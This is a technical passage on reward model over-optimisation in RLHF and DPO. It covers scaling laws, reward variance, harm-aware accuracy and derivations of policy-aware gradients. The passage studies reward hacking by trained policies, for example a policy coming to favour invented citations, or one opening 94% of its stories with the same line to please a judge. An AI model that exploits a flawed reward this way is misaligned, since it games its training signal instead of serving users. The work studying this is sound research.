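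Adding a KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, as stopping early would, but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. This supports judging reward models by their fit, but the proxies all shared the same architecture, training recipe and source of comparisons. The later studies that find accuracy uninformative about policy quality compare reward models that differ in more than size.

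Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. It is less clear how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this number but identified no explicit law for it.

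### A wrong target or an unfinished optimisation

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the optimiser raised the proxy score, but the policy became worse because the proxy was wrong. A policy can also be poor because training ends far from the policy that the reward induces. The regret formula in the first section assumes exact optimisation, which PPO only approximates.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, measured this second shortfall separately. They began with the largest reward gain that is possible for a given KL divergence. Averaging both sides of the equation behind DPO, $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = r - \beta\log Z_r$, over $\pi_r$, then over $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtracting gives

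$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_r}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_r\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_r)\big].$$

The same gain equals a covariance over responses from the reference policy, as in Shapira and colleagues' formula, so a developer can estimate it before any training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 responses per prompt, using a 1-billion-parameter model for summarisation and a 7-billion-parameter model for a safety task.

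Best-of-$n$ came close to the limit at every divergence. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, stayed well below it, even in the best runs from an extensive search over settings. These experiments score policies with the same reward that the optimiser uses, so errors in the reward model cannot explain the gap.

However, a low reward for a given divergence does not always mean worse responses. Gao and colleagues also found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, but at equal proxy scores the two methods had similar gold scores, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

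### Reward variance and the speed of training

Accuracy, in the sense of the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, does not depend on the size of the gaps between scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that these gaps strongly affect how fast a policy learns. They define reward variance as the variance of the model's scores over responses from the current policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn responses:

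$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms are policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. In the simplest case each response has its own adjustable number, its logit, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. Without a KL penalty, each logit then changes at the rate

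$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $V$ is the policy's current average reward. If there are two responses whose rewards differ by $\Delta$, and the better one has probability $p$, its log-odds grow at the rate $2p(1-p)\Delta$.

Suppose a policy gives a good response about half the time, a mediocre one about half the time, and an awful one once in a million. A perfectly accurate reward model scores them 0.01, 0 and −1, respectively. Another scores them 1, 0 and 0.5, wrongly ranking the awful response above the mediocre one. Training with the second model raises the good response's probability from 50% to 90% in about 6.6 units of time, compared with about 660 for the accurate model.

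With a KL penalty, the accurate model's small gap would also change where training ends. At $\beta = 0.1$, its induced policy gives the good response only 52.5% of the time. Multiplying all its scores by 100 would solve both problems here, and developers commonly normalise rewards. But scaling a whole batch by the same factor still leaves a weak signal on prompts where the scores are close together.

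Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over training prompts. A thousandfold drop in V therefore multiplies this lower bound by ten. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy, and to any language model that generates text token by token, though the proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly, so the policy takes a long time to leave the flat region.

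Their second theorem assumes a separate logit for every response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly compared with another whose accuracy is at most $2/N$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. A reward model that ranks one excellent response on top and all the others backwards has accuracy $2/N$, because that is the share of pairs that contain the excellent response. Training on it can still lead the policy to give that response.

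Because reward variance depends on the policy, a reward model that works well for one language model may train another slowly. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters were consistent with the theory. In some of them, training on a proxy with higher variance gave better results than training on the ground-truth reward.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

Reward variance summarizes all of a policy's responses in one number. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which individual errors matter. It extends the logit rule above to responses that share features. A response gains from its own score only if that score exceeds the policy's current average, and the gain is proportional to how often the policy already gives that response.

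An error in a response's score is usually harmless if the wrong score is below the starting policy's average score. That average only rises during training, so the response keeps losing probability however large the error is. The exception is an error on the best response, which the policy then fails to learn.

According to Shang and colleagues, errors on responses that the starting policy rarely gives are also harmless. Their proof covers a fixed training time, and the starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that time grows. The result is therefore consistent with the example of invented citations, where an overrated response went from one in a thousand to 96% of the policy's output over longer training. If we treat the flawed and the ordinary citations as two responses and drop the KL penalty, the flawed one takes about 500 units of time to reach 50%, so a developer who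 stops early may never see the problem. The good response in the previous example took 6.6 units to go from 50% to 90%.

Some reward model errors speed up learning. In one simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best response a true reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre response had a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and three bad responses each had a reward of −1. The average reward is 0, so the mediocre response's logit initially grows at a rate of 0.4 and the best response's at only 0.05. The policy shifts almost all its probability to the mediocre response and stalls there, because gradients become tiny when one response dominates. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the average drops to −0.9. The best response's logit now grows at 0.095 and the mediocre one's falls, so the policy moves directly toward the best response. Shang and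 colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response has a low enough starting probability.

One familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one. Giving a bad response a middling score can also be harmful if the policy produces that response often at the start of training, because the policy may keep producing it instead of improving.

An error that helps the optimiser can still make the induced policy worse. If the simulation includes a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy gives the best response 42% of the time and the mediocre one 58%, because the mediocre response is nearly as good and much more common in the reference policy. The reward model that scores the mediocre response at −1 instead induces a policy that almost always gives the best response and has a regret of 0.086. A loss that measures regret after exact optimisation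 would penalise this error, even though the error speeds up real training.

The theory covers a single prompt and exact gradients, but Shang and colleagues found similar behaviour in a language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one. Rewarding only fully correct responses taught it both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest.

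### Testing a harm-aware measure of accuracy

Shang and colleagues used the analysis to modify the standard accuracy measure. Each test example has a preferred response $y^+$ and one or more rejected responses $y^-_k$. Ordinary accuracy counts an example as correct if $y^+$ has the highest score. Harm-aware accuracy counts it as correct if

$$\max_k r(x,y^-_k) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\; \bar V(x)\big\},$$

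where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of ten responses from the starting policy. The measure thus forgives a ranking error when every rejected response scores below the policy's average.

They tested it on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each one against 13 public reward models on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, with three runs per combination. Another public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold model. The figures below come from the averages in their tables. The last two columns show how much of the best available improvement a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy on each measure.

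| Policy | Rank correlation with improvement: ordinary | Harm-aware | Loss when choosing by ordinary accuracy | By harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.1 | 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B | −0.2 | −0.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3% | 3% |

The new measure improves the choice of reward model for the two Llama models, but it selects the same reward model each time, so these are not two independent successes. It makes the choice slightly worse for OLMo. For Qwen, it ranks the reward models in the same order as ordinary accuracy, because misranked responses almost never score below the policy's average. This Qwen model had no instruction training, so its own responses probably score low. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.56 to differ from zero at the 5% level, and none of the correlations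 here does. Giving more weight to responses that the policy is likely to produce did not consistently help either.

The effect of the reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward depended heavily on the policy trained with it. It ranked 82.8% of the UltraFeedback pairs correctly. Of the 13 reward models, it produced the largest improvement in OLMo (0.28) and the smallest in Llama-3.2-3B (0.22). However, it lowered the true reward of Llama-3.2-1B by 1.9 and of Qwen by 1.0.

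Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark with different prompts, predicted policy quality less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the 13 reward models but gave Llama-3.2-3B its second-largest improvement.

### Generative reward models in online training

The reward models discussed so far produce a score. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies language models that read two responses and write a verdict. Answer-only judges give the verdict immediately and are trained on labelled examples. Thinking judges write out their reasoning first and are trained by reinforcement learning that rewards correct verdicts.

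The task was creative writing. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where votes decided the winner of each pair. It agreed with 79% of held-out votes. Smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, were trained on its labels for other human-written stories. Each smaller judge was then used to train policies by online DPO, in which the current policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and the policy is updated with the DPO loss.

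On a fixed set of human stories, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. But when the gold judge compared the policies trained with each kind of judge, the answer-only judges produced the better peak policy in seven of eight matched settings. Their average advantage was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in five of the eight settings.

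The pattern also appeared within the training of a single thinking judge, where a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. In another comparison, the policy that learned from a trained thinking judge peaked at 803 points but ended at 501, below the 542 reached with an untrained judge.

Policies trained with thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. The larger drop resembles the one Gao and colleagues observed and suggests that the policies were optimizing the wrong target. In a separate test with an answer-only judge, lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak from 357 to 1,122 points, so the stronger penalty had been limiting the policy in that test. Raychev and colleagues caution that the two kinds of judge differ in training method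 as well as format, so comparing them cannot establish that written reasoning causes the larger drop.

### Learned judges in place of people

These results all depend on the gold model. Raychev and colleagues used a second, larger judge to compare the best policies from two of their settings. It preferred the answer-only policy in 42 of 80 comparisons (95% interval 42% to 63%), so it did not confirm the advantage. The gold judge was an answer-only Qwen3 model and may share preferences with the answer-only judges that learned from it. It also gave high ratings to a policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line. A regular reader would notice this repetition, which a judge cannot detect when it sees only two stories at a time.

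Shang and colleagues also had a GPT model compare each trained policy with its starting point. Across the 13 policies in each group, the rank correlation between ArmoRM's scores and GPT's win rates is about 0.5 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.8 for Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo. The worst failure by both measures was a Llama-3.2-1B policy that lost 1.9 in reward and won only 0.9% of its comparisons. The measures differ more on ordinary cases. For Llama-3.2-3B, GPT gave the lowest win rate to the policy from the most accurate reward model and the highest to the policy from the least accurate one, a sharper reversal than in ArmoRM's scores.

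A gold model is also a more convenient labeller than a person. Gao and colleagues' gold model gave consistent labels, whereas human annotators often disagree. It also gave each response a single score, which rules out the cyclic preferences that Munos and colleagues and Xing studied. Real users give even less feedback than annotators do. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges between users and chatbots and found that about 82% of the users' next messages contained no clear feedback and only 1% were positive. Some users also objected when the chatbot rightly refused a request.

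If the gold model and the proxy share an error, a policy can exploit it without lowering its gold score, so these experiments may understate over-optimisation. They still show that a more accurate reward model can produce a policy that scores lower with a fixed evaluator. But the divergence at which true reward peaks, and the size of the later fall, may be quite different when people judge the outputs.

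## The gradient of a policy-aware loss, compared with Bradley-Terry

Since accuracy on comparisons is an unreliable guide to the finished policy, a developer might prefer to train the reward model to minimise the regret of its induced policy, $\pi_\phi$. Only the $J(\pi_\phi)$ term of the regret depends on the reward model, so lowering the regret means raising $J(\pi_\phi)$. The gradient $\nabla J$, taken with respect to the reward model's parameters $\phi$, is the direction that raises $J$ fastest. Because the induced policy has a closed form, we can compute this gradient exactly and compare it with the one that Bradley-Terry training follows.

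### Deriving the gradient

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The logarithm of the induced policy is

$$\log \pi_\phi(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r_\phi(y)}{\beta} - \log Z_\phi.$$

The first term does not depend on $\phi$. The derivative of the last one is an average over the policy's own responses:

$$\nabla \log Z_\phi = \frac{1}{Z_\phi}\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_\phi(y)/\beta}\,\frac{\nabla r_\phi(y)}{\beta} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[\nabla r_\phi].$$

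Together these give

$$\nabla \log \pi_\phi(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla r_\phi(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[\nabla r_\phi]\Big).$$

A change in the parameters therefore makes a response more likely only if it raises that response's reward by more than the policy's average.

The policy value is $J = \sum_y \pi_\phi(y)\big[r^*(y) - \beta\log(\pi_\phi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))\big]$, in which $\phi$ appears both outside and inside the brackets. The product rule gives

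$$\nabla J = \sum_y \nabla\pi_\phi(y)\Big[r^*(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] - \beta\sum_y \pi_\phi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\phi(y).$$

The second sum is zero, because it equals the derivative of the total probability, which is always 1. In the first sum, replace $\nabla\pi_\phi$ with $\pi_\phi\nabla\log\pi_\phi$, and the log-ratio with $r_\phi/\beta - \log Z_\phi$:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}\Big[\big(r^* - r_\phi + \beta\log Z_\phi\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\phi\Big].$$

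The constant $\beta\log Z_\phi$ drops out for the same reason. Substituting the formula for $\nabla\log\pi_\phi$ leaves

$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\phi}\big(r^* - r_\phi,\; \nabla r_\phi\big),$$

averaged over prompts. Feng and colleagues derive this formula for DPO, where the policy itself defines the reward, and note that it also holds for a separate reward model if the policy optimisation is exact. Without a closed form for the policy, the gradient takes more work, and later methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

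The first argument of the covariance is the amount by which the model underrates a response. The second is how much that response's reward would change with each parameter. A parameter should increase if doing so raises the rewards of underrated responses more than those of overrated ones, with each response weighted by its probability under the policy. The gradient is zero when the reward changes from adjusting the parameters are uncorrelated with the remaining error. The model may still misrate responses at that point, but small changes in the parameters can no longer improve the policy.

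For a reward that is linear in some features, this condition describes an ordinary least-squares regression of the true reward on the features. The regression weights each response by its probability under the induced policy, so the weights depend on the solution.

To compare the gradient with Bradley-Terry training, we need it in terms of pairs. The covariance of two quantities equals half the average product of their differences over two independent draws. Writing $\Delta r = r(y) - r(y')$,

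$$\nabla J = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\big(\Delta r^* - \Delta r_\phi\big)\big(\nabla r_\phi(y) - \nabla r_\phi(y')\big)\Big].$$

### The Bradley-Terry direction

For a single pair, let $p^* = \sigma(\Delta r^*)$ be the true probability that people prefer $y$. The expected Bradley-Terry loss is $-p^*\log\sigma(\Delta r_\phi) - (1-p^*)\log\sigma(-\Delta r_\phi)$, and its derivative with respect to $\Delta r_\phi$ is $\sigma(\Delta r_\phi) - p^*$. Training moves against this derivative, in the direction

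$$-\nabla\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\sigma(\Delta r^*) - \sigma(\Delta r_\phi)\big)\big(\nabla r_\phi(y) - \nabla r_\phi(y')\big)\Big].$$

The last factor is the same in both formulas, and the constant $1/(2\beta)$ affects only the step size. The formulas differ in which pairs they average over and in how they measure the error on each pair.

Bradley-Terry training uses pairs from $\mu$, while the policy-aware gradient uses pairs that the induced policy would produce. A response that the policy never gives has no effect on this gradient. A response that makes up half the policy's output has a large effect, even if no annotator ever saw it.

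The policy-aware gradient measures the error as a difference in reward gaps, while Bradley-Terry training uses a difference in choice probabilities, which the logistic function compresses when the gaps are large.

| True gap | Predicted gap | Error in the gap | Error in the choice probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −0.46 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −0.22 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | −0.016 |
| −1 | 6 | −7 | −0.73 |

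In each of the first three rows, the model overstates the gap by 2, which at $\beta = 1$ multiplies the policy's odds by 7.4. The Bradley-Terry gradient is about 30 times as large in the first row as in the third, where people choose the better response 98% of the time at the true gap of 4 and would choose it 99.8% of the time at the model's gap of 6. In the last row the model is confidently wrong, but the gradient is only 1.6 times as large as in the first row because the error in the choice probability cannot exceed 1.

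Both gradients are zero at the true reward, so these differences change the best achievable fit only when the reward class does not contain the true reward.

### The three-response example again

In the earlier example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ have true rewards 0, 1 and −1, and the reward model is $r = wf$ with $f = 0, 1, 2$. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$. With 90% of the labelled pairs comparing $a$ with $b$ and 10% comparing $b$ with $c$, maximum likelihood gave $w \approx 0.71$.

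Suppose training starts from $w = 0$, where the induced policy equals the reference policy. The Bradley-Terry direction is

$$0.9\,(0.731 - 0.5) + 0.1\,(0.119 - 0.5) = 0.17,$$

so training increases $w$. The policy-aware gradient is the covariance of $r^*$ and $f$ over three equally likely responses, which is −0.33. The two methods thus disagree about the sign of the first step.

At $w = 0.71$ the Bradley-Terry gradient is zero, but the policy-aware gradient is −0.82. The next table shows where the difference comes from. Each gap in the table is the longer response's reward minus the shorter one's.

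| Pair | Share of labelled pairs | Share of the policy's pairs | True gap | Predicted gap | Contribution to Bradley-Terry | Contribution to $\nabla J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ | 90% | 8% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.055 | 0.01 |
| $b$, $c$ | 10% | 33% | −2 | 0.71 | −0.055 | −0.44 |
| $a$, $c$ | 0% | 16% | −1 | 1.42 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Total | | | | | 0 | −0.82 |

The other 43% of the policy's pairs contain the same response twice and contribute nothing to the gradient. Under maximum likelihood, a small error on the common pair balances a large error on the rare one. The policy produces the common pair much less often, so the two errors no longer balance.

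The policy-aware gradient reaches zero at $w \approx -0.33$. The induced policy produces $a$ 45% of the time, $b$ 32% and $c$ 23%. Its expected true reward is 0.091 and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.036, so $J \approx 0.055$. By comparison, $J$ is −0.440 for the maximum likelihood policy and 0 for the reference policy.

The best policy with an unrestricted reward has a value of 0.309, so the policy-aware fit obtains only 18% of the available improvement. Better training cannot recover the rest, because the reward model is missing a feature. The policy-aware fit even gives the best response slightly less often than the reference policy does, because the only way to make $c$ rarer within this class is to favour $a$.

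The policy-aware reward predicts human choices worse than a model that assigns 50% to every pair. Its expected Bradley-Terry loss is 0.764, compared with 0.693 for that model and 0.634 for maximum likelihood. A developer who selected reward models by held-out loss would discard it.

Changing one factor at a time shows that nearly all of the harm in this example comes from the choice of pairs. If we keep the labelled pairs but measure errors in reward gaps, the fit moves only from 0.71 to 0.70. If we keep the logistic error but draw the pairs from the current policy throughout training, the fit moves to −0.29, with a policy value of 0.054. The compression would matter more with larger reward gaps.

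But the policy-aware objective is harder to optimise. For a reward that is linear in its parameters, the Bradley-Terry loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The policy value has no such guarantee. At $w = 10$ the policy gives $c$ almost every time and has a value of −2.1, but the gradient is only −0.0005 because the policy's responses barely vary. Bradley-Terry training has a gradient of −0.33 at the same point and moves away from it quickly. A reward model trained through its policy can therefore stall when the responses vary too little, as Razin and colleagues found for policies.

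### The KL term and the scale of the reward

A developer might be tempted to leave out the KL penalty and choose the reward model whose policy has the highest expected true reward. The same derivation then gives

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\phi}[r^*] = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\phi}\big(r^*,\; \nabla r_\phi\big).$$

The gradient no longer contains the term $-r_\phi$, which came from the penalty. Without this term, the gradient is not zero even when the reward model is exactly right.

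Suppose the reward model is $r_\phi = s\,r^*$, where the scale $s$ is adjustable. The derivative with respect to $s$ is $\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\phi}(r^*)/\beta$, which is positive as long as the policy gives responses of different quality, so training keeps increasing $s$. The results below are for the three responses, now with a reward model that can score each of them freely.

| Scale $s$ | Probability of $b$ | Expected true reward | KL divergence | Policy value $J$ |
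|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.575 | 0.266 | 0.309 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.948 | 0.892 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99995 | 1.098 | −0.098 |

Scaling up the reward has the same effect as lowering $\beta$, so a loss without the KL term trains the reward model to cancel the penalty the developer chose. The KL term adds $-\mathrm{Cov}(r_\phi, \nabla r_\phi)/\beta$ to the gradient, which counteracts this scaling, and the two parts of the gradient balance at $s = 1$.

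Even with the KL term, a reward from a misspecified class suits only the $\beta$ used to train it. In the example with $r = wf$, the best weight is about −0.33 at $\beta = 1$ but −0.084 at $\beta = 0.1$. If a developer trains the reward for $\beta = 1$ and then optimises a policy against it with $\beta = 0.1$, the policy value is −0.06, which is worse than no training, whereas the weight −0.084 would have given 0.13. The maximum-likelihood weight does not depend on $\beta$, but it gives a lower policy value here, about −1.1.

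### Estimating the gradient from labels

The policy-aware gradient contains $r^*$, which nobody can observe. The Bradley-Terry gradient also contains $r^*$, but only through the choice probability $\sigma(\Delta r^*)$. Let $\ell$ be 1 if the annotator prefers $y$ and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $\ell$ is $\sigma(\Delta r^*)$, so using $\ell$ in place of this probability gives an unbiased estimate of the Bradley-Terry gradient from a single label.

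A single label cannot give an unbiased estimate of $\Delta r^*$. Any estimator assigns one number to $\ell = 1$ and another to $\ell = 0$, so its expected value is a linear function of $p^*$. But $\Delta r^*$ is the logit, $\log\big(p^*/(1-p^*)\big)$, which is not linear. Using more labels doesn't help if their number is fixed in advance. With $n$ labels on the same pair, the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in $p^*$ of degree at most $n$, which cannot equal the logit because the logit is unbounded as $p^*$ approaches 0 or 1.

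An unbiased estimate of the logit exists if the number of labels can vary. If new annotators compare the same pair until one of them prefers $y$, and $N$ is the total number of votes, then the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N-1}$ has an average of exactly $-\log p^*$. The same procedure for $y'$ gives $-\log(1-p^*)$, and subtracting the first sum from the second estimates the logit. But at a true gap of 4, getting one vote for the worse response takes 56 votes on average, so this method is impractical for the pairs that Bradley-Terry training discounts most.

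An approximate correction needs one label per pair. Dividing the Bradley-Terry error by the slope of the logistic function gives

$$\frac{\ell - \sigma(\Delta r_\phi)}{\sigma'(\Delta r_\phi)},$$

whose average is close to $\Delta r^* - \Delta r_\phi$ when the prediction is nearly right. If the true gap is 1 and the model predicts 1.5, the average is −0.58 and the correct value is −0.5. If the model predicts 3, the average is −4.9 and the correct value is −2.

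The correction also adds noise. At a predicted gap of 0, a label contributes either 2 or −2. At a predicted gap of 4, it contributes 1.02 if the favourite wins and −55.6 if it loses. If the predictions are right, the variance is 4 at a gap of 0 and 57 at a gap of 4. Bradley-Terry training gives lopsided pairs little weight, which is sensible when the class contains $r^*$, because labels on such pairs carry little information about the size of the gap. The compression is harmful only when the model cannot fit all pairs at once, so that reducing the error on some pairs increases it on others.

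Correcting the choice of pairs requires a second adjustment, which weights each labelled pair by how much more often the policy would produce it than it appears in the data. Weighting cannot help with pairs missing from the data, such as $a$ and $c$ in the example. Feng and colleagues instead choose the sampling distribution so that drawing the pairs makes both corrections approximately.

The developer can also replace the true reward $r^*$ in the policy value with $W(y)$, the probability that people prefer $y$ to a random response from a fixed opponent, such as the reference policy. One label from such a comparison is an unbiased estimate of $W(y)$, so ordinary labels on the policy's responses can estimate the new gradient, $\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\phi}(W - r_\phi, \nabla r_\phi)/\beta$, without bias.

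Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the right target in any case. They want an evaluation to rank single responses as people do and to weight each response by how often the model gives it. They prove that only averages of $h(p)$ do both, where $p$ is the probability of winning a comparison and $h$ is any increasing function. Ordinary win rate sets $h(p) = p$. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting $h$ to the logit gives the average true reward minus the opponent's average, so expected reward belongs to the same family.

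The choice of $h$ matters once there is a KL penalty. In the three-response example, with the reference policy as the opponent, $b$ wins 70% of its comparisons, $a$ wins 50% and $c$ wins 30%. Adjacent win rates differ by 0.2, while the corresponding true rewards differ by 1. With $\beta = 1$, a policy that maximises win rate produces $b$ 40% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the policy that maximises $J$. A smaller $\beta$ would correct the difference here because the win rates are evenly spaced. In general, win rates compress large reward gaps more than small ones, so no single $\beta$ corrects for this.

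### Reasons to train a reward model anyway

A reward model might seem unnecessary if a developer could measure policy value well enough to follow its gradient. A developer with access to $r^*$ would naturally optimise the policy against it, and one with only labels on the policy's responses could still use them to update the policy directly towards a higher win rate.

The main argument for a reward model is that it can be reused. Without one, a run of 1,000 updates with 500 responses each would require 500,000 new labels, because the optimiser needs a score for every response it samples. Even distinguishing a win rate of 52% from one of 50%, with a margin of two standard errors, takes about 2,500 comparisons. A reward model learns from earlier labels and can score responses to new prompts, as well as new responses to old ones, without new labels and with little computation.

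The prospect of reuse is a weaker reason to train a policy-aware reward model than an ordinary one, because the policy-aware fit is tuned to a particular reference policy, set of prompts and $\beta$. The example above shows how badly it can transfer when $\beta$ changes. A developer who expects to train many policies from one reward model has a reason to prefer a fit that does not depend on these choices, provided the class of reward models is rich enough for that fit to be accurate.

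The other reply is that a reward can be easier to learn than a policy. A language model builds a response token by token, so its probability for the first token has to reflect how good the continuations are likely to be. A reward model only has to score the finished text. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses where this difference is large. The reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of its $d$ features. A reward model can use this sparsity, and its average squared error on reward gaps is at most of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ after $n$ comparisons, ignoring smaller factors. DPO also has to learn the expected value of the second token, which depends on all $d$ features, so its error is at least of order $d/n$.

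Ignoring constants, these rates favour the reward model only when $n < d^2/(k\log d)$, which is about 29,000 comparisons for $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 5$. Beyond that point, the bounds don't establish which method is better. Shi and colleagues also trained both kinds of model on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences, starting from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The separate reward models did better than DPO's implicit reward when comparisons were few.

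A better objective may not lead to a better policy. Zhang and Ranganath report that methods which optimise win rate directly did worse in practice than their theory suggests. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

### Direct preference optimisation under misspecification

DPO can have the same mismatch between reward fit and policy quality, even though it has no separate reward model. For any policy $\pi_\theta$, the implicit reward $r_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ induces that same policy, so both gradient formulas apply with $r_\theta$ in place of $r_\phi$. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry gradient, with pairs drawn from $\mu$ and errors measured in choice probabilities.

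Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which DPO makes the policy worse even with unlimited data. Three responses have true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform, and a single parameter $\theta$ gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. A negative $\theta$ favours the second response, which is the best. But if nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO increases $\theta$ because the first is better, and this makes the second response less likely.

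The proof is for large $\beta$, but the example is simple enough to solve at $\beta = 1$. As the share of comparisons between the first and third responses approaches 100%, DPO's $\theta$ approaches 1. The probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and the expected true reward falls from 1 to 0.85. Maximising $J$ over the same policies gives $\theta \approx -1$, which raises the probability of the best response to about 66% and the expected reward to about 1.42. If most comparisons were instead between the first two responses, DPO would also make $\theta$ negative.

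Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with two-stage RLHF, which would improve the expected reward in the example if the separate reward model has learned the true rewards. Shi and colleagues make the comparison for each combination of reward class and policy class, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation.

| Reward class contains $r^*$ | Policy class contains $\pi^*$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
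| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good as RLHF, and sometimes better |
| No | No, and both classes express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO have equal value |
| No | No, and one class is more expressive | Either can be better |

The three-response example with $r = wf$ fits the third row if the policy class contains exactly the policies those rewards induce. DPO and two-stage RLHF both give $w = 0.71$. Online DPO, which draws its pairs from the current policy, gives −0.29 and does much better. Shi and colleagues prove that such cases exist. In the first row, however, they find an example where online DPO falls short of RLHF even with the sampling scheme of Feng and colleagues. That scheme matches the policy-aware gradient only up to an error that grows with the squared difference between true and implicit reward gaps, and if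 the policy class is too narrow, no policy in it makes this difference small.

The paper's experiments with the same GPT-2 model agree with the table. Freezing the first half of the network narrowed the policy class, and RLHF then did better than online DPO. With a weak reward model and a fully trainable policy, online DPO did better. However, the runs with a strong reward model used the true reward network as the reward model, so they measure the advantage of a perfect reward rather than one learned from labels.

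Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more sweeping objection to DPO in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the optimal RLHF policy gives the preferred response the higher probability in every comparison. This condition fails when the reference policy's log-odds against the preferred response are at least $\Delta r^*/\beta$.

The two-response example from the first section is such a case. The reference policy gives the better response 20% of the time, so the log-odds against it are 1.39, while $\Delta r^*/\beta$ is 1 at $\beta = 1$. The optimal RLHF policy and DPO with unlimited labels both give the better response 40.5% of the time. They agree because DPO's loss is lowest when $\beta$ times the change in log-odds equals the true reward gap, and the closed-form RLHF solution satisfies the same equation. When the policy class is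 flexible, the condition therefore identifies cases in which both methods leave the worse response more likely, because the KL penalty outweighs the reward gap. It does not separate the two methods.

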